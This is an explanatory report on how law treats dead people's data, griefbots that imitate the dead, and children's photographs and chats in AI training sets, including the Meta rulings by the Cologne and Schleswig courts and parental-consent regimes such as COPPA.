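| France | No legal ground needed under the GDPR, but his daughter can object | Medical confidentiality continues; health researchers may use the record unless he refused in writing |
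| Denmark | The GDPR applies until January 2030, so the developer must pass the balancing test | The GDPR's stricter rules for health data apply until January 2030; medical confidentiality continues |
| England | No data protection | Medical confidentiality continues, and the NHS would honour an opt-out he had registered |
| California | No right to object to training | HIPAA applies until January 2070, with the exception for research on the dead |

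In all four places the daughter owns the copyright in the posts until the end of 2090, but this probably will not help her much. In California she would have to register the copyright before she could sue, and then overcome a defence of fair use. In France and Denmark the developer could rely on the EU's data-mining rule unless someone had reserved the rights.

Everywhere, the man's health record is safer than his posts, mainly because the developer has to request it from a hospital, which has legal duties and can refuse. The developer can copy the posts without asking anyone, and outside Denmark no data protection rule requires it to consider the man's interests first.

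If the record shows that the father had Huntington's disease, the diagnosis is arguably also information about his daughter, because each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the disease. In France, Denmark and England, she could invoke her own data protection rights over the diagnosis for as long as she lives, provided the developer could tell whose daughter she was.

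## Who may authorise a chatbot that imitates a dead person?

In most places, anyone who has a dead person's messages can use them to make a griefbot without asking the heirs. CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones* describes startups that build griefbots from emails, photographs and voice recordings. Many mourners also make their own with an ordinary chatbot. A right to object to AI training would not stop most griefbots, because they can work without any training on the dead person's data.

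### How people build griefbots

Fine-tuning trains a finished language model further on one person's messages. The developer pairs the messages she received with the replies she sent. The training works as it did on web text, except that the model now learns to predict her replies. Given enough pairs, the model will reproduce her spelling, jokes and habit of answering in one word. To save money, developers often leave the original parameters unchanged and train a small extra set, called an adapter, which they load alongside the model.

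A developer can also imitate a dead woman without training a model on her messages, so the model's parameters stay the same. The developer keeps her messages in a searchable file and writes instructions that describe who she was and how she talked. If her son asks about a holiday in Cornwall, the program looks up her messages about Cornwall and gives them to the model along with his question. The model then writes a reply in her style.

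Some griefbots do not need the dead person's messages. For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had talked to a simulation of a dead person for at least a month. Seventeen used Doubao, a general-purpose assistant from ByteDance. One man taught ChatGPT his late friend's favourite phrases. A woman gave the bot a written account of how she and her boyfriend had met and fallen in love.

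A voice-cloning program reduces recordings to a numerical profile of the voice, which a speech generator uses to read any text aloud. Another program can animate a photograph so that the lips match the words. Commercial services combine these steps. According to De Gruyter's *Resurrection Consent*, one called You, Only Virtual lets users upload someone's texts, emails and voice conversations to create what it calls a "versona".

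Suppose a woman had told every company she dealt with not to train AI on her data. After her death, a chatbot that imitated her by looking up her messages in a file, without being trained on them, would not breach that refusal, though she would probably have minded it more than training. A refusal therefore has to mention imitation if it is to cover such a chatbot.

Deleting a dead person's data from a griefbot is easier than removing it from a general model, whose parameters mix the effects of millions of people's writing. A griefbot company can delete one person's file, adapter and voice profile without affecting anyone else's. It has to delete all three, because an adapter still works after the messages are gone. Deletion becomes hard again if the company has used its customers' uploads to train a shared model. Deleting the company's copies also leaves the original messages on the phones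 of everyone the dead person wrote to, and any of them could build the bot again.

### Donors, recipients and users

Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska (2024), in *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars*, distinguish three roles. The data donor is the person whose data go into the griefbot, whether or not she agreed. The data recipient has the data needed to make one, usually because the donor wrote to them. The service interactant is the griefbot's intended user. The paper uses three invented products to show how these people's interests can conflict.

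MaNana is an app that imitates dead grandmothers. Bianca uploads texts and voice messages from her grandmother Laura, who died seven years ago. She cannot afford the fifty-euro monthly subscription, so she uses the free version. One evening, while she is cooking carbonara from Laura's recipe, the bot advises her to order it from a delivery service instead. Bianca feels that she has disrespected Laura's memory and wants to say goodbye to the bot, but the app only lets her delete her own account. Bianca is both the recipient of the messages and the user of the bot, and Laura died before she could have had an opinion about griefbots.

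The second product, Paren't, has the donor's full consent. Anna is dying and spends her last months training a bot for her eight-year-old son, Sam. His father introduces Sam to the bot after the funeral. The bot corrects Sam when he speaks of his mother in the past tense, and later starts describing how they will soon meet in person. Both parents agreed to the bot, but Sam is too young to understand what it is.

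With Stay, the donor consents but the users do not. Henry, a 67-year-old in palliative care, secretly makes a griefbot for his two adult children. His son, Simon, ignores the invitation and keeps getting reminders, some of them written by the bot. His daughter, Rebecca, finds the conversations comforting at first and then exhausting. She asks the company to switch the bot off, but it refuses because Henry paid for twenty years in advance.

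Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska derive a principle of mutual consent from these cases, under which both the donor and the user must agree. They would restrict griefbots to adults and keep them off social media, except for those imitating historical public figures. They would also require companies to tell users about the risks and to retire unused bots in a dignified way.

The principle is stricter for users than for donors, because a company can ask a user like Simon before it contacts him but cannot ask a dead donor like Laura. Öhman and Floridi would have banned families from recreating relatives who had not consented. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska reject this as unworkable, partly because a company would struggle to verify that a dead person had agreed. They propose that the app ask the recipient questions instead, such as whether the two ever discussed how the donor wanted to be remembered.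 These questions might make a thoughtful granddaughter hesitate, but they would not stop anyone else, and in practice they leave the decision with whoever has the messages.

### A stranger, a sister and a video app

The person who builds the bot may not have known the dead person. Jennifer Crecente was 18 when her former boyfriend murdered her in Texas in 2006. In October 2024 an internet alert led her father, Drew, to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users create characters for others to talk to. Someone had used her name and her yearbook photograph. The profile presented her as an expert on video games and journalism, perhaps because she had been confused with her uncle, a well-known games journalist. Character.AI removed the bot after the uncle complained in public, and said that it broke the company's rules against impersonation. The family was able to get it removed only because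 her father had happened to find it. Control over Jennifer's data would not have prevented the bot, because making it required none of her messages.

Stacey Wales made an AI imitation of her brother, Christopher Pelkey, whom Gabriel Horcasitas shot dead in a road-rage confrontation in Arizona in 2021. At the sentencing in 2025, she played a video in which Pelkey seemed to address the court. Wales had written every word, so it was not a chatbot. She used family photographs and a YouTube video to make the avatar (O'Grady, 2026, *'Digital resurrection' leaves legal, moral questions to the living*). The avatar first introduced itself as a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI" (WBHM, *After an Arizona man was shot*).

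Wales wanted the maximum sentence for Horcasitas but kept that out of the script. She says she avoided anything she was not sure her brother would have said, so she did not have him forgive his killer. This was a fine distinction, because the avatar told Horcasitas, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives", according to CBS News, and the family's own lawyer called the video a message of forgiveness.

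The judge also took an omission from the avatar's statement as a sign of Pelkey's own character. He told the family that they had demanded the maximum sentence, and then said of Pelkey, "I didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence", according to PetaPixel's *Slain Man's AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025). Wales had left out the request because she did not want to attribute her own anger to her brother. The judge imposed the maximum anyway, ten and a half years, which was more than the prosecution had asked for.

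On 30 September 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. It found that the judge had relied on the video and that the video was unreliable, as Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) explains. The state and the family had argued that the video was clearly the sister's work and no different from others that courts see at sentencing, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026). The case suggests that a label does little to weaken the impression that the dead person is speaking. But the ruling concerned fairness to Horcasitas, not whether Pelkey's family had the right to speak as him.

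A company may treat everyone as authorised to imitate a famous dead person. When OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making AI videos, in September 2025, living people could appear in other users' videos only if they had opted in. This rule did not cover historical figures. OpenAI's earlier rules for chatbots, which Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska quote, made a similar exception. Users soon produced videos of Martin Luther King and the actor Robin Williams, and a daughter of each asked people to stop. In October OpenAI paused depictions of King at his estate's request and said that representatives of recently deceased public figures could have those figures' likenesses blocked. Dead people could thus be depicted by default, and only their representatives could opt them out. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora.

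### The case for letting families decide

Mourners have long talked to the dead, at gravesides and in letters, and are not expected to ask permission. Many psychologists regard a continuing bond with a dead person as a normal part of grief. *Can chatbots preserve our relationships with the dead* concludes that talking to a griefbot cannot truly continue the old relationship, but might support such a bond.

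Most of the people Li and Lan interviewed said their griefbots had brought them relief, and one woman described hers as a crutch. A friend had told another woman that what was done was done and that she had to move forward. The bot was available at any hour, and she did not have to worry about wearing it out. A third woman felt guilty because she had sometimes thought, while her grandmother was suffering, that death might be a mercy. She talked it over with the bot and felt forgiven, although she knew the forgiveness was not real.

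Several users also tried to protect the dead. The woman with the crutch told the bot about her grandmother's illnesses and youthful regrets but left out anything the family would be ashamed of. When a bot's answers seemed wrong, users corrected it. One told hers, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." These users acted as fairly conscientious proxies, though nobody had appointed them or checked what they did.

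This evidence is limited. Li and Lan recruited participants from social media spaces where people discuss digital mourning and required at least a month of use, so anyone who had tried a griefbot and hated it was unlikely to take part. They had no comparison group and did not measure grief before and after use. They acknowledge that their participants may have been unusually open to the technology and that its long-term effects are unclear.

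In *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) studied how people in trials at the University of Colorado Boulder engaged with different griefbot designs. According to Metzger (2026), in *Artificial resurrection*, the results surprised the team, who had expected the bots to feel creepy. Hulick (2026), in *AI ‘ghosts’ can comfort mourners*, reports a small study suggesting that a bot can feel real if it fits the user's emotions, even when its facts are wrong.

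Another argument for family choice is that the data may be the family's own. A granddaughter who describes her grandmother to a chatbot from memory is using her own recollections. Requiring the grandmother's consent would restrict what the granddaughter may say about her own life. This argument is strong for a private bot that she built from memory. It is weaker for one that a company built from the grandmother's letters, and it does not support a bot that strangers can talk to.

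### Mnemonic distortion

If comfort does not depend on accuracy, users have little reason to notice errors. Helena Ward, a philosopher at Oxford, examined the consequences in *Conversational AIs and Mnemonic Distortion* (3 November 2026), which SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) quotes at length. Ward calls it "mnemonic distortion" when a griefbot's false statements about a dead person enter the user's memory of that person. Some of the user's beliefs about the person then come from the bot, and in the worst case these replace what the user remembered.

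According to SmarterArticles, users cannot tell which of a griefbot's answers repeat what the dead person wrote, which extrapolate from their views, and which are invented, because all of them appear in the same voice on the same screen. Ward compares this to reading a biography of an author the reader knows well. Because much of it is familiar and correct, the reader also believes the new parts, including any that the biographer made up. SmarterArticles adds that users tend to overestimate how accurate language models are and to trust a source more when it responds to them, and that grief can impair their judgement.

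Unlike a photograph, a griefbot produces new claims about the person it imitates, and Ward argues that users will get these claims even if they want closeness rather than information. A man who asks his simulated father about today's news, for example, comes away with a belief about what his father would have thought.

Li and Lan recorded one such case. A woman showed her simulated grandmother an old photograph, and the bot described a windy day when the woman had refused to wear her scarf and wrapped it around her grandmother's neck instead. The woman could not remember this. She wondered whether she had forgotten it or the bot had invented it, and the only person who could have told her was dead. The case illustrates the danger that a user will adopt a bot's invention as a memory, although this woman did become suspicious. A user who was fully convinced would be harder to identify in an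 interview, because she would report the scarf as a memory.

Ward concedes that memory is unreliable even without AI. A brother's account of a childhood holiday can replace a person's own memory of it. People also edit their memories on purpose. One of Li and Lan's interviewees was letting herself forget her father's sternness because she did not want him to be like that. Ward claims only that griefbots carry a distinctive risk, which depends on their design.

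A bot that looks up messages in a file could show the original message beside its answer and mark any answer that has no source. Fine-tuning makes this harder because the adapter does not record which messages led to which reply. A bot could also talk about the dead woman instead of speaking as her. Both measures would also help the donor, since fewer people would mistake the bot's words for hers.

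### What the dead would have wanted

*Digital Cloning of the Dead* (Iwasaki, 2024) used a survey experiment in the United States to test how much the dead person's own wishes matter to the public. Some respondents read that the person had consented to digital resurrection, and others read that the person had refused. The resurrection was socially acceptable to 58 per cent of those who read about consent, compared with 3 per cent of those who read about a refusal. The two groups' ratings were about two points apart on a five-point scale of acceptability.

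The very large difference in acceptance between consent and refusal is good evidence that people expect a refusal to bind the family. Consent matters less than one might expect, since about four in ten respondents did not call the resurrection acceptable even when the dead person had agreed to it. But we can learn little from this comparison about the usual case, in which the dead person never mentioned the subject.

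For people who died without stating a wish, Iwasaki relies on another survey result, that 59 per cent of respondents opposed their own digital resurrection. He concludes that the law should require the dead person's prior consent, because a default should match what most people want. A majority of 59 per cent would not settle the matter alone, but the two possible mistakes are also unequal. An opt-in rule could leave someone who would have liked a griefbot, but never said so, without one, which was the case for everyone who died until recently. If the rule is opt-out, someone who would have hated the idea could be imitated by a chatbot producing words she never wrote. Philosophers dispute whether this can harm her after her death, but a person planning her affairs has reason to prefer the risk of going without a griefbot.

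Survivors may see it differently. Respondents were thinking about themselves and did not have to imagine a particular daughter who missed them. Many people who dislike the idea might make an exception for a grieving daughter.

### Three remedies

In 2023 Edina Harbinja and other legal scholars in Britain suggested that people could write "do not bot me" into their wills. The clause is easy to add and specifically addresses chatbots, unlike a French data directive, which concerns the person's data in general. But many people die without a will, and a clause in a will mainly guides the executor and the heirs, so a former colleague with ten years of the person's emails may never see it. Before his death in 2014, Robin Williams arranged for a 25-year ban on commercial use of his image, but Sora's users still made videos of him.

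Victoria Haneman, an American law professor who writes about "the law of digital resurrection", would give the estate a limited time after the death to have the dead person's data deleted. This would help people who left no instructions, and the data could be deleted before anyone used it to build a bot. But the executor would have to act while the family is in mourning, and deletion would destroy letters and photographs that other relatives may want for reasons unrelated to AI. It also would not prevent a bot like Jennifer Crecente's, which someone could make from a name and a picture, or one that a granddaughter built from her own memories.

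The strictest remedy is to allow a griefbot only if the donor personally opted in. This protects people who never thought about griefbots and prevents an heir from selling a dead parent's voice. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska's worry about verifying consent seems less serious for future deaths, since a service could record the donor's agreement while she is alive, as Stay does with Henry. But the rule would exclude almost everyone who has already died. Most of the people Li and Lan interviewed would also count as wrongdoers, unless their relatives had agreed before they died.

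All three remedies are hard to enforce against a determined user. Stories circulated in 2021 about a man who had used the website Project December to talk to a simulation of his dead fiancée. OpenAI reportedly cut off the site's access to the model it ran on because the site had broken OpenAI's safety rules. Project December came back with its own technology and still offers to simulate the dead.

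*A Right to Be Left Dead*, a law review article, argues for a narrow individual right against unauthorised reanimation, which yields to critical interests of the living. It would make sense for the rules to depend on who can use the bot. A refusal by the dead person should bind everyone, as nearly all of Iwasaki's respondents seemed to think. If she expressed no wish, a close relative could make a private griefbot for their own use, but a public or commercial one would need her prior consent. These rules would have prohibited the Crecente bot and MaNana's advertisements, but not the grandmother's scarf. They would not settle disputes between relatives. If Rebecca wants a private bot of her father and Simon finds the idea unbearable, the law can probably do no more than make sure that Simon never has to hear from it.

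### What replica laws cover

Legislators have mostly treated the imitation of dead people as an entertainment industry issue, and their laws deal with digital replicas, which are realistic computer-generated versions of a person's voice or appearance.

New York has had special rules for dead performers since 2021, and in December 2025 it tightened them to require consent from heirs or executors. California's law, in force since January 2025, covers anyone whose name, voice or likeness had commercial value when they died, and sets minimum damages of $10,000. It makes exceptions for uses such as news, documentary and satire. In 2025 the Danish government proposed a broader right in copyright law that would protect ordinary people as well as artists against realistic imitations. The NO FAKES bill, which members of the US Congress reintroduced in April 2025, would also cover everyone.

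China relies on more general law. Under its Civil Code, a dead person's spouse, children or parents can sue anyone who violates that person's name, likeness, reputation or privacy. Rules from 2023 also require services that edit faces or voices to tell users to get consent from the person whose face or voice is edited, but a dead person cannot give it.

| Law or proposal | Whose replica | Training or outputs | How long after death |
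|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Performers | Outputs, such as films, recordings and concerts | 40 years |
| California | People whose likeness had commercial value | Outputs, in films, shows and sound recordings | 70 years |
| Denmark (2025 proposal) | Everyone | Outputs that someone shares with the public | 50 years |
| China's Civil Code | Everyone | Mainly outputs | As long as close relatives survive |
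| NO FAKES bill | Everyone | Outputs, and some tools for making replicas | 10 years, renewable up to 70 |

None of these replica rules requires permission to train a model on a dead person's messages. NO FAKES comes closest, because it would also make companies liable for products designed mainly to imitate particular people without authorisation, but that liability would depend on what the product does, not on its training data. In China, relatives can separately ask for a dead person's data to be deleted, which could remove the material for a griefbot.

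The definitions also leave out the most common kind of griefbot, which only writes text. Because it has no voice or face, the American and Danish rules would hardly apply to it, however well it imitated the person's style. Most of these rules also concern publication or commercial entertainment, rather than a mourner's private conversations with a bot.

These rules offer little protection to private people such as Bianca's grandmother, Laura. New York and California would not protect her because she was not a performer and her likeness had no commercial value. The Danish proposal would cover an imitation of her voice only if someone shared it with the public. In China, Laura's children could sue if MaNana's advertisements damaged her reputation. Bianca, who made the bot herself, could do so only if Laura had left no spouse, children or parents.

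## How do children's data end up in training sets?

Adults often put young children's photographs on the web. A parent posts one on a blog, or a kindergarten posts one after a summer party, and years later a developer may collect it along with billions of others. Older children also provide data themselves when they open accounts, sometimes with a false date of birth, and tell chatbots about their homework and friends. Some developers exclude minors' accounts from training, but this doesn't exclude photographs of children posted from adults' accounts.

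### Photographs scraped from the web

LAION-5B, which the German non-profit LAION released in 2022, lists the web addresses and captions of about 5.85 billion images but does not contain the images themselves. A developer downloads the images and trains a model on each one with its caption, so that the model learns which words go with which shapes and faces. The makers of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, used parts of this list.

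Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* reports that the organisation's investigators found photographs of 358 Brazilian and 362 Australian children in a review of less than 0.0001 per cent of the dataset, or fewer than 6,000 images. The dataset surely contains many more, but the proportion cannot be scaled up to the whole because the investigators were looking for children from two countries, not drawing a random sample.

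Some captions made the children easy to trace. The caption on one photograph of two boys in front of a mural gave their full names, their ages (three and four) and the name of their preschool in Perth.

Training on children's photographs can harm children who aren't in them, including those whose parents never posted pictures of them. According to Human Rights Watch, training on real children's pictures enables a model to produce a convincing likeness of any child, and people have used models trained on this dataset to make sexually explicit deepfakes of other children.

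LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023, after the Stanford Internet Observatory found known images of child sexual abuse in it. The cleaned version that LAION released in August 2024 no longer included the photographs that the investigators had reported, but LAION had only deleted the links to them. The pictures could still be on the original websites, where another crawler might find them, and on the disks of everyone who had already downloaded them. Deleting the links also did not remove the pictures' influence on the parameters of models that developers had already trained on the old version.

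In 2025, Rachel Hong and colleagues published a larger audit of DataComp CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion images and captions that its makers had gathered from web crawls between 2014 and 2022. In a sample of 0.1 per cent, they found credit cards, passports and job applications, as well as children's birth certificates, passports and health information. CommonPool's makers had used a program to detect and blur faces, but Hong and colleagues estimated that it had missed about 102 million faces.

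Outsiders could carry out both audits because LAION and DataComp published their datasets. Most commercial developers do not publish theirs, so nobody outside the companies can tell how many children appear in them.

### Why a Cologne court let Meta proceed

The owners of social networks can use many photographs that crawlers cannot easily copy. In April 2025, Meta announced that from 27 May it would train its AI on the public posts of EU users aged 18 and over, including photographs, videos and comments from years earlier. It had planned to start in June 2024 but postponed after regulators raised concerns.

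Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a German consumer organisation, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an emergency injunction. The court refused on 23 May after a summary examination, in which it had to decide only what was more likely than not. The organisation later published the judgment.

The judges noted that adults, schools, kindergartens and clubs post pictures of minors, which could end up in the training data despite Meta's precautions, and said they had taken this into account. They then applied the balancing test for legitimate interests. Meta had a genuine commercial interest in building an assistant familiar with regional customs, and they saw no reliable way to do this with anonymised or synthetic data. Because anyone could already see the posts or find them with a search engine, they did not expect training to have many new social or professional consequences.

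The judges also relied on the opportunity to object. Users had about six weeks to do so before training began, or they could make their posts private. They acknowledged that these options help a person in somebody else's post only if the account holder acts, and that institutions such as schools and kindergartens could not object at all. A kindergarten could keep a photograph out of training only by removing it from public view.

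The judges also found that users had no reason to expect such training before 26 June 2024, the start date Meta had first announced. If a kindergarten posted a picture of a girl at its summer party in 2019, for example, nobody could have foreseen that Meta would train on it, and neither she nor her parents could object to its use. Even in such cases, the judges did not find that the child's interests outweighed Meta's. They considered that one person's details would probably be lost in so much data. Meta had also said that it would not reuse data that people wanted removed, so a model would retain less about them after later rounds of training.

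This is plausible for Lena if she appears in one picture. It is less plausible for a child whose father has posted her picture and nickname every day since she was born, because models are more likely to memorise data that occurs often. Heise's *Cologne ruling* adds that Meta's de-identification measures covered full names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details, but did not conceal faces, which are usually what identify children in photographs.

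### Sensitive information about someone else

Article 9 of the GDPR sets stricter rules for sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, and legitimate interests are not enough to justify using it. One exception covers information that a person has plainly made public about themselves. The Cologne judges agreed that this exception does not apply when a user posts about somebody else, because people can give up this protection only for themselves. Article 9 would therefore still seem to prohibit using a mother's public post about her son's epilepsy.

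But the Cologne judges thought the ban should apply only once the son, or someone acting for him, asked for the post to be taken out. The EU Court of Justice had held in 2019 that a search engine has to apply the ban only after the person concerned asks it to remove a result, and the judges thought the same should hold for AI training that does not target anyone's sensitive data. Otherwise, they reasoned, nobody could train generative AI on large datasets in Europe, although EU lawmakers want Europe to lead in trustworthy AI. They were not certain of this interpretation, and said that a court hearing the full case would have to consider referring the question to the Court of Justice.

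Parents can type their son's name into a search engine and see what comes up, but they cannot search Meta's training data. If they do not know that his grandmother mentioned his epilepsy in a public post, they have no reason to ask Meta to do anything about it.

Lawyers disagreed sharply about the judgment. Freshfields, a commercial law firm, praises it in *Higher Regional Court of Cologne backs Meta's AI training* (2025) for providing legal certainty and warns that a blanket ban would make AI training in Europe virtually impossible. Pesch objects in *AI hot mess* that the GDPR does not allow anyone to process sensitive data on the basis of legitimate interests. She also thinks too little is known about what models memorise to justify the judges' confidence about the risks. Her legal argument is more persuasive. The practical difficulty that worried the judges is real, but it is a reason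 for lawmakers to write an exception. The judges instead inferred one from the fact that lawmakers had not written it.

Pesch also reports accounts from two people who attended the hearing, one of them involved on the consumer organisation's side. They said the judges suggested that Meta delay training by two or three months or begin with only one of its platforms, and Meta refused. At that point the judges thought that pooling Facebook and Instagram posts would break the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that restricts large platforms from combining personal data across services. A day later they ruled that the law covers only the deliberate linking of one person's data across services. Hamburg's data protection commissioner, who supervises Meta locally, had announced at the hearing that he would try to stop the training in Germany. He dropped the plan after the judgment to keep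 the European position consistent.

### The Schleswig ruling

SOMI, a Dutch foundation, tried again in another court on 27 June 2025, a month after Meta had begun training. It argued that Meta was processing children's data and that people without accounts had no effective way to object.

The Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court (2025) agreed with much of this. Its judges found it obvious that training on adults' public posts would involve data about children, since adults mention them and post pictures of them. In the judges' view, Meta's protective measures had not effectively ruled this out. Meta had conceded that its model might reveal personal data about private individuals, though it called the probability extremely low. The judges inferred that if the model could do this despite instructions not to, the data had to be in the model and therefore in the training set. They also thought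 someone could at least partly reverse Meta's de-identification.

They rejected the comparison with search engines because not everyone affected can find out whether Meta has used their data, which is much the same reason the comparison fails for a child. In their view, the ban in Article 9 covers sensitive data that users post about unregistered people without their consent, and no balancing of interests can change that. Hamburg's commissioner told them that Meta was very probably breaking this rule.

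Even so, the judges refused the injunction because SOMI had applied too late. German courts issue emergency injunctions only in urgent cases, and usually expect an application within about a month of learning of the problem. SOMI had known of Meta's plans since 14 April but waited more than ten weeks to apply. It argued that the extent of the training had become clear only at the Cologne hearing. The judges found that Meta's announcement had already covered everything SOMI complained about, including the use of posts by kindergartens, because adults run those accounts too.

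The finding about children therefore worked against SOMI, the organisation that had raised the issue. The more obvious it was in April that Meta would train on pictures of children, the less excuse SOMI had for waiting until June to go to court. Pesch finds this reasoning unconvincing because SOMI was challenging training that was already under way rather than a future plan. Her objection is especially strong for children like Lena, who had no say in when SOMI went to court.

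The judges dismissed the application on procedural grounds, so their criticism of Meta had no legal effect. According to the court documents summarised in Tar (2025), *Meta sees German injunction bid over AI training rejected in privacy case*, Meta had probably violated EU privacy law, which Meta denies. The probable violation concerned only sensitive data about people without accounts. That would include a picture of Lena in a hospital bed, but normally not one of her on a swing. Meta could still rely on the balancing test for the swing picture, and the judges did not say what the result should be.

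SOMI has since begun a collective action in Germany. MLex's *Meta faces German lawsuit over AI data use, manipulative chatbot design* (2026) reports that SOMI seeks damages for users and better safeguards for the minors and adults whose data Meta used for training. Unlike the two emergency applications, a full case could lead to a referral to the Court of Justice.

### What an objection covers

Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) published advice for users in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) on the day training began. It explains that people can object without giving reasons, but that their objection does not cover pictures of them on other people's accounts. Meta may train on those unless the account holder also objects, so the authority suggests asking the account holder to object or delete the picture.

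Suppose Lena's parents each object to Meta using their own accounts for AI training. Meta can still use the picture of Lena's birthday that her aunt posted and the one of the kindergarten party that the kindergarten posted. The parents can ask the aunt to object, but that would keep out all of her public posts, even those unrelated to Lena. They can only ask the kindergarten to take its picture down or hide it. To do either, they have to know that the pictures exist, and a football club or another child's parents may have posted others.

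Meta has a separate form for people without an account and asks them for more detailed information and supporting documents. The authority describes the form as a way to object to Meta's use of data from other sources, such as public websites and licensed collections. According to Pesch, Meta has no procedure for objecting to data that somebody else shared through their own Facebook or Instagram account. A parent who has found a picture of their child would probably do better to get it deleted, which also prevents other developers' crawlers from finding it.

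Parents would have to do all of this before training, since an objection does not affect models Meta has already trained, according to the authority.

### Children's own accounts and chats

To exclude children's accounts, Meta relies largely on the age users gave when they signed up. Children often lie about their age. In research that the British regulator Ofcom published in 2022, about a third of 8- to 17-year-olds with a social media profile were registered as 18 or over. The survey was British and covered several platforms, so it does not show how many children Meta's European training includes. But a rule about minors' accounts does not protect a 14-year-old who claims to be 20. Pesch notes that Meta has no effective safeguards for such accounts. The child's parents may not know that the account exists, and the child may never read Meta's email about training.

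A teenager may tell a chatbot about an eating disorder or a crush that she would never mention in a public post. The Cologne judges did not examine Meta's training on such chats because the consumer organisation had limited its application to public posts. In May 2025 the Hamburg authority said that users could not object to training on their chats. By September, according to Pesch, Meta's objection form covered chats with its AI as well as public posts.

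Other people can also enter a child's words into a chatbot. Meta says it does not train on private messages between friends and family unless someone in the chat shares them with its AI. If Lena, now ten, writes to her grandfather about being bullied, and he asks Meta's assistant how to reply, he may turn her message into training data. Excluding minors' accounts would not prevent this, because he is an adult. The same goes for a teacher who pastes a pupil's essay into a chatbot for help with marking, if the provider trains on chats.

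### How developers try to exclude minors

Leading developers differ in how they treat children's chats. Anthropic does not allow anyone under 18 to use its Claude app. It asks users to confirm their age, and its software flags users who mention in a chat that they are minors, so that staff can review and close their accounts. This misses children who don't mention their age.

Google lets younger children use Gemini through accounts their parents manage. When it introduced this for under-13s in 2025, it said it would not train on their data, so nobody has to object on behalf of these children. The protection applies only if a parent has set up such an account, and it does not cover a child who borrows her mother's phone and uses Gemini through her mother's account.

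OpenAI accepts users from the age of 13 but requires a parent's permission until they are 18. Parents who link their account to their child's can opt the child's chats out of training. Teenagers whose parents don't link accounts have to opt out themselves.

In January 2026 OpenAI began to predict users' ages from signals such as their stated age, how long they have had their account and the times of day they are active. If the system classifies someone as probably under 18, ChatGPT applies stricter content rules. Adults misclassified as minors can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document. OpenAI introduced the system to protect teenagers from unsuitable answers, not to keep their chats out of training, though a developer could use the same prediction for both.

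Few developers publish error rates. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that OpenAI's age-classification system had at one stage classified about 12 per cent of minors as adults. At that rate, a developer using it to exclude minors from training would still include about 120,000 of every million teenage users. The developer could lower that number by treating more doubtful cases as minors. This would misclassify more adults, but the developer would lose only some chats from its training data. Developers therefore have much less reason to tolerate missed children when selecting training data than when deciding who may see adult content.

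Estimating age from faces is no more exact. When NIST tested age-estimation programs in 2024, the most accurate was off by an average of about three years on a large set of visa photographs. That is too imprecise to tell 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds, but it should be enough to recognise most four-year-olds. A developer could run a similar program over the photographs in adults' posts and leave out those that seem to show a young child. The program would miss some, as CommonPool's face detector did, and it would not catch captions and comments that mention a child without showing her. But it would protect Lena in the kindergarten's picture without anyone having to find the picture first.

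## Can a parent consent for a child, and for how long?

A company that wants to train on a child's data can ask a parent for permission instead of filtering the data out. Many countries require parental permission for some uses of children's data, because a parent can usually judge the risks better than a ten-year-old. But the laws differ on when a company has to ask, and few settle whether the parent's consent is still valid once the child is an adult.

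### How COPPA works

American online services have needed parents' consent since 2000 under COPPA, a rule the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. The latest version, the FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of its changes.

COPPA covers websites and apps directed to children under 13, and any other service that actually knows it is collecting personal information from a child that young. If a service is directed to children but its main audience is older, it may ask visitors their age and apply COPPA's rules only to those who say they are under 13. It must ask neutrally, without a default age, but does not have to check the answer.

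The company then tells the parent what it wants to collect, why, and who else will receive it. With a few exceptions, it must get the parent's consent before collecting anything, and it must take reasonable care to check that the person consenting is the parent. The FTC accepts several ways of doing this. The parent can use a payment card, as long as the account holder is notified of each transaction. They can answer multiple-choice questions that a 12-year-old in the same household could not. Or they can send a selfie and a photo of an official identity document, which software compares and a trained employee checks.

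These methods are better at showing that someone is an adult than that they are the child's parent. For example, an aunt with a credit card would pass. An industry programme that certifies compliance also warned that children increasingly have their own debit cards. The FTC replied that it had seen no data on children under 13.

After consenting, a parent can still review what the company has collected, have it deleted and forbid further use. The company also needs separate consent to give the child's data to third parties, unless the service cannot work without the disclosure. The FTC states that disclosing data to train AI never qualifies for this exception. A father can therefore let his son use a drawing app but refuse to let its maker pass the drawings to an AI developer, and the maker may not exclude the boy for that reason.

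This requirement wouldn't apply to a company that trains its own model on the drawings, because the company doesn't disclose them to anyone. The father's ordinary consent would seem to be enough if the notice mentioned training. Many of the companies with the most data from children also build their own models, so the separate question would often not come up.

### Four other approaches

In the EU, the GDPR sets the age of digital consent at 16 and lets member states set it as low as 13. An online service offered directly to a child below that age needs a parent's consent only if consent is its legal basis for processing the child's data. A developer that relies on legitimate interests instead, as Meta did, does not have to ask a parent.

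India's data protection act of 2023 treats everyone under 18 as a child and requires a parent's verifiable consent for almost any use of the child's data. Companies can check the parent's identity and age against details they already hold, or through a digital token from an authorised service. The act also bans tracking children and targeting advertising at them, with some exemptions, and a parent cannot waive the ban.

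Brazil's new child protection law, in force since March 2026, requires social networks to link the accounts of users under 16 to a parent's or guardian's account. This gives parents more oversight but is not permission for AI training. An older data protection law requires a parent's consent for children under 12, though the regulator accepts other legal grounds if the child's best interests prevail. When the regulator let Meta resume AI training on Brazilians' posts in 2024, it required the company to exclude the accounts of under-18s, regardless of their parents' wishes.

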